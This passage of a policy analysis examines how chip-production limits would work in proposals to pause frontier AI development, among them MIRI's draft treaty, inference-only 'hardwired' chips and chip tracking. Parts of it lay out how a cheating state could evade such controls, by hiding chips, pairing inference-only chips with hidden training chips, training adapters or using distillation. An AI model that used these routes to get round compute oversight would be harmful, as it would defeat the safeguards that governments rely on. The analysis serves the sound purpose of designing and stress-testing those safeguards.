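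The controls on China show little about whether ASML would survive a general halt, because ASML could sell the machines barred from China to other countries. They also don't show how Taiwan, South Korea or Japan would respond to losing access. Any of them might start to develop its own machines if it thought the halt unfair or permanent. Judging by ASML's record, that would take well over a decade, so new competitors are unlikely to undermine a pause of a few years.

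China is different because it has already started. If it stayed outside a moratorium that stopped chip production everywhere else, Huawei would start with less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei doubled its output every year, it would need at least four and a half years to reach Nvidia's 2026 level. It might not grow that fast, because it would need far more memory than China now makes.

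*The Closing Window* lists losing track of new chip production as one way governments could lose the option of restraining AI, and rates it as difficult to reverse. This would usually happen because the supply chain had spread to more companies and countries. A new way of making chips without a giant fab could also cause it, but the paper calls this unlikely soon because new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature. It recommends export controls to keep the supply chain concentrated or, at a minimum, to limit chipmaking equipment to countries likely to accept inspections later.

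That advice fits the ban on EUV sales to China better than it fits the years of DUV sales. But the paper doesn't consider the chance that export controls help to create a second supply chain, which CSIS fears. If one appeared in China, its fabs and lithography companies would still be few and large, and inspectors could watch them much as they could watch TSMC and ASML. But Dutch and American officials could no longer limit production there by refusing licences, so a moratorium would need China's consent to limits that they can still partly impose today.

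## How have supply limits been written into proposals for a pause?

Almost every detailed proposal for a pause lets some chip production continue. The proposals differ in which chips fabs may make and what happens to existing chips. Those choices largely determine how much training hardware developers would have when the pause ended.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In October 2026, more than two dozen academics, including David Krueger, released a working paper on a "hardwired pause", in which fabs would switch to chips that can run models but not train them. *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, would set limits based on how long a cheater would need to build dangerous AI. *How to Catch a GPU* would stop production only at fabs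 that inspectors can't track, unless tracking failed altogether. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* would take apart both the chips and the factories.

| Design | New AI chips | Existing AI chips | Chipmaking equipment | Training-capable chips when the pause ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Continue under monitoring, with an optional yearly cap | Stay in use at monitored sites | Each sale needs American and Chinese consent | Several times the starting stock without a cap, about the same with a tight one |
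| MIRI's fallback | None | Stay in use at monitored sites | As above | Fewer than at the start |
| Hardwired pause | Inference-only chips | Registered, checked and gradually phased out | Controls on EUV machines | Few, but working fabs could make more |
| Breakout time | Limited as far as needed | Limited as far as needed | Oversight or a halt at ASML | However many keep a cheat two to three years away |
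| Tracked production | Continue if inspectors can track them | Brought under control | Tracked as well, if smaller clusters become dangerous | Can keep growing |
| Dismantling | None | Dismantled | Fabs dismantled | None |

### MIRI's draft: monitored production and a possible cap

MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, and require approval for runs above 10²². Member countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a smaller, unmonitored cluster would be too slow to be useful for forbidden training.

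Under Article VI, inspectors would track new chips through production, packaging and sale until they were installed in a declared facility. A plant that couldn't be monitored would have to stop making AI chips until inspectors could monitor it. Members would normally allow chip sales to one another and refuse sales to non-members.

The rule on equipment is stricter. One member could sell AI chipmaking equipment to another only if the treaty's Executive Council agreed unanimously, and the Council would at first consist of the United States and China. MIRI's researchers justify the difference on the grounds that a chip is useful for a few years, while a country could keep making chips with the equipment long after it left the treaty.

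Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* estimates that AI chips last only one to three years under heavy use, which supports the first half of that argument. That range seems too short to apply generally, because rental prices for the four-year-old H100 rose in 2026. But even a chip that lasted five or six years would wear out long before a lithography machine.

The draft would also let the Council cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year at a level that allows "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion". In the stock model used earlier, owners retire a fifth of their chips each year. Replacing only those chips would keep the stock level and require less than a fifth of the output at the start of the pause. If the cap also let the stock grow by a tenth each year, output could be about a quarter of its starting level, and the stock would be about a third larger after three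 years.

A cap that allowed only replacement chips would be very expensive for chipmakers. If Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell in proportion to output, it would drop from $107.6 billion a quarter to about $19 billion, a loss of roughly $350 billion a year. Scarcity might raise the price of the remaining chips and offset some of that loss. TSMC and the memory companies would also lose orders, so Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the cost of a decision they had no vote in. MIRI's researchers acknowledge costs to industry and financial markets but don't estimate them.

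The Council's voting rule makes the production cap less likely than the limit on equipment. The United States and China must both agree before the Council can approve the sale of a lithography machine or impose a cap. A deadlock would therefore block new machines but let fabs run at full capacity on the ones they have, which would slow growth in chip output only after a year or more.

The draft is also unclear about what counts as AI chipmaking equipment. Its definition includes lithography machines that make AI chips, but the draft doesn't restrict sales between members of equipment for other advanced chips. The same EUV machine can make both kinds of chip. If a buyer could get one by promising to make only phone processors, the treaty would need inspectors in the fab to enforce the promise.

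The draft also restricts supply through Article VIII, which covers research into better AI chips and better ways of manufacturing them. If the Council prohibited this research, a cap on the number of chips would come close to capping computing power, because new chips would be no faster than old ones. But the same manufacturing advances improve phones and computers, so the prohibition would affect far more than AI.

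The treaty would also restrict research on training methods. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, almost threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below a single H100 within three years to provide the same protection.

### The overhang MIRI accepts

The draft doesn't cap chip production, so the stock of chips could grow four- to sevenfold in three years, much as it would under a simple cap on training. MIRI's researchers accept this because people could keep using existing AI services, and because they think inspectors can tell whether chips are running old models or training new ones. They don't intend the restrictions to end on a fixed date. Governments might keep them in place, for example, until safety researchers had a record of solving problems over many years and a cautious, internationally monitored AI project existed. A sudden burst of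 unrestricted training looks unlikely under those conditions.

The overhang is more dangerous if a country breaks the treaty. If China held a tenth of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents and could use all of its chips in one run, it could complete 10²⁷ operations in about six days. A stock six times larger would cut that to one day, but the difference hardly matters because other governments probably couldn't respond within six days. For a run of 10²⁹ operations, the larger stock would cut the time from about 19 months to a little over three. The extra chips would therefore add most to the danger if a threatening model needed far more compute than today's largest models.

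MIRI's researchers estimate that if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They doubt that the extra warning would justify shutting off all AI chips, as long as monitoring works and members are willing to enforce the rules.

To deter withdrawal, the treaty requires 12 months' notice. A departing country would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A government that had decided to race for superintelligence seems unlikely to comply, and MIRI's researchers themselves cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite sanctions. They suggest stronger options that the draft leaves out, such as switches that let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, or keeping important hardware in third countries.

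If monitoring new chips proved impossible, MIRI's fallback would be to end AI chip production. Inspectors would then only need to confirm that fabs were closed or making other products. Existing models could keep running, but the number of chips available to run them would gradually fall. After three years, roughly 55 to 85 per cent of the original stock might remain, depending on how chips age.

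### Chips that run models but can't train them

The hardwired pause is meant to keep the benefits of inference while preventing the stock of training hardware from growing. Fabs would stop making training-capable chips for perhaps ten years and make inference-only chips instead, according to *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus article by two of the paper's co-authors. These chips would restrict the operations that training needs, and they could also block any model that hadn't passed safety standards.

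In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday write that owners of existing chips could keep them at first, but would have to register them and let inspectors confirm that the chips weren't being used to train new models. These chips would be phased out as production of inference-only chips increased. Some training-capable chips could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared, transparent research.

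Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so designers can't make an inference-only chip just by leaving out one circuit. One approach is to give the chip plenty of memory but little arithmetic capacity. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that a typical AI chip uses only a single-digit percentage of its arithmetic capacity while generating text, because it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. A chip with the same memory speed and a tenth of the arithmetic capacity could generate text nearly as fast, but anyone violating the pause would need about ten times as many chips for the same training run.

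Another approach is to build the model into the silicon. The Canadian company Taalas does this, and AMD has agreed to buy it, according to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*. Its first chip contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Taalas claims that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for one user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but *Hardwired* notes that nobody had published an independent test. The chip is already about as large as a single chip can be, so at the same density a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 of them.

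Analysts told Network World that few companies would want hardware that becomes obsolete along with its model. A pause would weaken that objection, since no new frontier models would replace the old ones. But if someone discovered a dangerous fault in an approved model, its owner might have to replace the chips to fix it.

A more flexible chip could check for a licence before running. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks across a chip so that an attacker can't disable the licence check by tampering with one part. A later version could license only particular models or tasks. Designers would have to add these blocks to new chips, which, according to the paper, would take years to replace older ones.

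*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives inference-only chips a "medium" feasibility rating and estimates that they would take one to four years to get ready. Chips already sold for inference aren't restricted enough. For example, someone has already described how to train models on Amazon's Inferentia. Future chips would have to be deliberately designed to be bad at training, and skilled engineers would look for ways around the restrictions.

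If fabs stopped making training-capable chips before the replacements were ready, chipmakers would lose most of their AI revenue and inference capacity would stop growing. But if fabs continued at their starting rate for two more years, the stock of training-capable chips would grow about two and a half times before the phase-out began.

Once inference-only chips were ready, this plan would probably cost chipmakers much less than a production ban, because TSMC could fill its fabs with the new designs. The effect on other suppliers would depend on the design. According to *Hardwired*, the Taalas chip needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. If such chips became standard, South Korea's memory makers could lose their AI business while TSMC kept much of its own. Chips with more memory and less arithmetic would have roughly the opposite effect.

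Customers might also pay more. Nobody would be allowed to train a competitor, so the companies that own approved models could become "privileged monopolists", as Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday put it in Mint. They want regulation to stop those companies from exploiting their position.

By the end of a ten-year pause, few of the original chips would still be in use. But an unplugged chip wears out much more slowly, so owners would have to destroy old chips under supervision instead of storing them. A rule in MIRI's draft would suit this purpose, since inspectors would count even a broken chip as working until they had confirmed its destruction.

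The fabs could still return to making training-capable chips. The first would ship after about four months if designers had kept suitable designs ready. At the output assumed for the start of the pause, fabs would need almost another year to replace the whole pre-pause stock, or less if they had expanded since. A hardwired pause would therefore replace an overhang of finished chips with an overhang of factory capacity. Factory capacity is easier to release gradually, because governments could license a limited number of training-capable chips each year.

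### Could inference-only chips help to train a new model?

Holliday told Nautilus that inference-only chips would prevent new training by humans or AI models. That is probably true if a developer has only those chips, but a developer who also had some hidden training-capable chips could use the two together.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes between using more inference to serve customers and using it to train a developer's own models. Reinforcement learning, now an important part of training frontier models, uses inference for training. The model runs inference to attempt many tasks, and the developer then scores the attempts and adjusts the model's weights. Inference-only chips could produce the attempts, leaving only the adjustments to the training-capable chips.

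On a rough calculation, a cheat with enough inference-only chips would need only between a quarter and a twelfth as many training-capable chips for this stage. Generating a word fragment takes about 2 operations for each of the model's internal numbers, and training on it takes about 6. Suppose a chip uses 5 per cent of its arithmetic capacity while generating and 40 per cent while training. Generation then takes 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of chip time and training takes 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15, so generation takes up 73 per cent of the total. If the developer trained on only one attempt in four, generation would take up 91 per cent. The saving would be smaller if the developer generated many attempts at once, because that uses more of each chip's arithmetic capacity.

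Restricting chips to approved models would block most of this. Reinforcement learning changes the model after every round, and a locked chip wouldn't run the new version. A chip with the original model built into its silicon couldn't load the new version either.

The Taalas chip, at least, leaves a gap in that protection because it accepts adapters, small sets of extra numbers that adjust how the built-in model behaves. A developer could use a few hidden chips to train only the adapter, load each new version onto the inference chips, and collect the model's next round of attempts for further training. The fixed model would probably limit how far this could go. Regulators could close the gap by requiring approval for every adapter, but that would include the adapters companies use for ordinary work, such as teaching a model the language of insurance claims.

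Neither kind of lock would stop an approved model from writing training material for a new one, a method called distillation. *AI breakout time* describes it as a quick and cheap way to get within one or two generations of the best models. Distillation mostly helps a follower catch up, although a developer could try to do better by keeping only the answers that pass a test. The developer would still have to train the new model on hidden chips. An approved model could also help a cheat by writing code and suggesting new training methods.

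Existing models could also become more capable through extra inference, as they could under a simple cap on training. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a model trained below 10²⁵ operations could perform like a frontier model this way. If developers have already trained dangerous models, governments need to concentrate on how people run them, according to Barnett and colleagues. Under a hardwired pause, regulators could limit that danger by approving only safer models, but data centres would fill with chips that could run any dangerous model approved by mistake.

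### Would finding 99.9 per cent of the chips be enough?

Krueger writes that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. Fithian expects a thorough count because the chips are expensive and leave records when companies make them, sell them or claim them as a business expense. A company that hid $10 million worth of computers from the American tax authority would lose a large tax saving.

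The evidence that a count could be nearly complete is strongest for big commercial owners. Five cloud companies own most AI compute, so a census could quickly find most of it. Tax records would be much less useful for detecting smuggling or a secret government project. MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty with those below 100.

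If 0.1 per cent of 50 million H100-equivalents stayed hidden, a cheat who gathered all of them would have 50,000. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, and those chips were probably faster than H100s. The same run would take at least twice as long on the hidden chips. But if the census missed 1 per cent, the cheat could gather 500,000, enough for a substantially larger project.

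Better training methods would make the hidden chips more dangerous over a ten-year pause. Suppose a run ten times the size of Astra's needs a million chips today. If training efficiency tripled every year, 50,000 chips could do it after less than three years, and 10,000 after a little over four. The run would still need at least 10,000 chips after ten years only if efficiency improved by less than about 60 per cent a year.

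Progress might slow that much if researchers lost access to large training runs. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write that a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Many of the hidden chips would also have worn out by then. Even so, a ten-year pause looks much safer with restrictions like MIRI's on algorithm research than with hardware limits alone.

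### Keeping a cheat two to three years away

*AI breakout time* starts from how long governments need to respond. It is modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The essay proposes that a skilled, well-funded group that broke an AI pause should need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. It defines these as the ability of AI to fully automate its own improvement or to help someone carry out an attack with biological weapons.

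The target is long because the estimates are very uncertain. Better AI models help developers build the next ones, whereas enriching one batch of uranium doesn't make the next batch easier to enrich. If governments aim for three years and are badly wrong, they might still have one year, but the same error with a one-year target might leave them only four months.

Under the essay's proposal, governments could permit more capable models if they allowed each owner fewer chips. A pause that permitted GPT-6 might provide the same breakout time as one that permitted only a weaker model but allowed each owner twice as many chips. If someone leaked a more efficient training method or released a powerful model, governments would lower either the limit on model capability or the limit on chips.

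Governments might already have to lower the limit on models. The essay guesses that developers are only one to two years from AI that can fully improve itself, and suggests destroying the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6. A cheat could still start from freely downloadable models, which are six to eight months behind, so the breakout time at the recent pace would be about 18 to 32 months. To meet a three-year target, chip limits would have to add the remaining 4 to 18 months.

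ASML is central to the essay's case that supply controls are feasible. Governments could put the company under strict oversight or stop its production entirely. The essay contrasts ASML's monopoly with the market for uranium centrifuges, whose specialised parts usually have Western, Chinese and Russian suppliers.

A halt at ASML would lengthen breakout time only slightly in the first years of a pause. By the end of the second year, EUV capacity would be about 20 per cent below the planned level. If a cheat had 20 per cent fewer chips as a result, and its progress was proportional to the number of chips it held, a 12-month breakout would take 15 months. The real delay would be shorter, because much of the stock would date from before the halt and AI companies could take wafers from phone makers. Under the same assumption about progress, removing half of a potential cheat's existing chips would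 immediately double its breakout time.

The Iran deal limited both the centrifuges Iran could run and the uranium it could keep. *AI breakout time* concedes that an effective pause would likewise need controls on existing chips. A halt at ASML would matter more in a long pause, because it would make it harder for a country that broke the agreement to rebuild or expand its chip supply.

### Halting only the fabs that inspectors can't track

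*How to Catch a GPU* treats a production halt as a penalty for escaping inspection. Fabs could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could follow the chips into a monitored data centre. If inspectors couldn't track production at one fab, that fab would have to stop. In the worst case, governments would halt all new production, but the paper describes this as unlikely because the supply chain has so few sites to watch.

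This gives chipmakers a strong reason to cooperate. TSMC might dislike having inspectors in its fabs, but would probably prefer them to losing its AI orders. The rule would be much weaker against a government outside the agreement. If China refused inspectors at an SMIC fab, for example, other countries could deny the fab machines and parts but couldn't order it to close.

The paper considers secret fabs for frontier AI chips infeasible today because of their size and complexity. Theft during transport is a more realistic problem, and stealing enough chips for a violation becomes easier as the number needed falls. The paper's proposed response includes tracking chipmaking equipment as well as finished chips.

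Continued production could make controlled chips a growing share of the stock, an advantage that a halt would lose. If every new chip had a secure licence or tracking device and the stock kept doubling every nine months, controlled chips would make up about 84 per cent of it after two years. MIRI's researchers object that the danger depends on the number of uncontrolled chips, not their share. In this example, nearly all of the original 50 million H100-equivalents would still be working, so governments would have to find or retrofit them anyway.

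### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

A supply limit would take effect mainly in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, but most of these proposals depend on the United States and China. MIRI's researchers estimate that if only the United States paused, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, another developer might catch up in a couple of years.

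Under the MIRI draft, countries that refused to join would lose access to new chips and chipmaking equipment, while members could keep using AI under supervision. That would give most countries a strong incentive to join, because they can't make advanced chips themselves. Taiwan couldn't easily join as a state because of its disputed status, so MIRI's researchers suggest an arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

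China could hold out much longer because it already makes its own AI chips. Fithian told Nautilus that other countries could slow a superpower that openly refused to pause, but imposing a pause would be much harder than agreeing on one. Krueger writes that the hardwired pause could work "without trusting China", though he does not mean without China's participation. Holliday told Nautilus that the paper covers only a plan in which both countries want to pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing too.

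Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown that it wants this. Krueger cites polls in which Americans favour a pause, and members of Congress who support one, but nothing comparable about China. Both countries would find the voting rule in the MIRI draft difficult to accept. Washington would have to let Beijing veto a sale of ASML's machines to Taiwan, Beijing would have to let Washington keep blocking machines for China, and the Dutch government would have no vote on either.

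Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that the two countries would have reason to keep an agreement, because a country that cheated could lose the benefits of cooperation for many years. In a simple version of this argument, the agreement is worth 1 unit a year to each country, and a government values next year's benefits at a fraction d of this year's. Keeping the agreement for good is then worth 1 ÷ (1 − d) units. To be worthwhile, cheating would have to bring a one-off gain of more than 10 units if d is 0.9, but only more than 5 if d is 0.8, which is why the three warn that impatient leaders could undermine a pause.

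The argument depends on the other country still being able to punish cheating afterwards. If a country expected superintelligence to give it a decisive and permanent advantage, future punishment might not deter it. Early detection would then matter much more than the long-term value of cooperation.

MIRI's researchers outline a gradual path to an agreement. The two governments would begin with joint declarations and chip tracking, then exchange confidential information about their AI systems and data centres. They would negotiate training limits and production monitoring only in the third stage. This is more realistic than asking for the whole treaty at once, but chips would keep accumulating during the talks. If the first two stages took two years and the stock kept doubling every nine months, inspectors would have to control about six times as much computing power.
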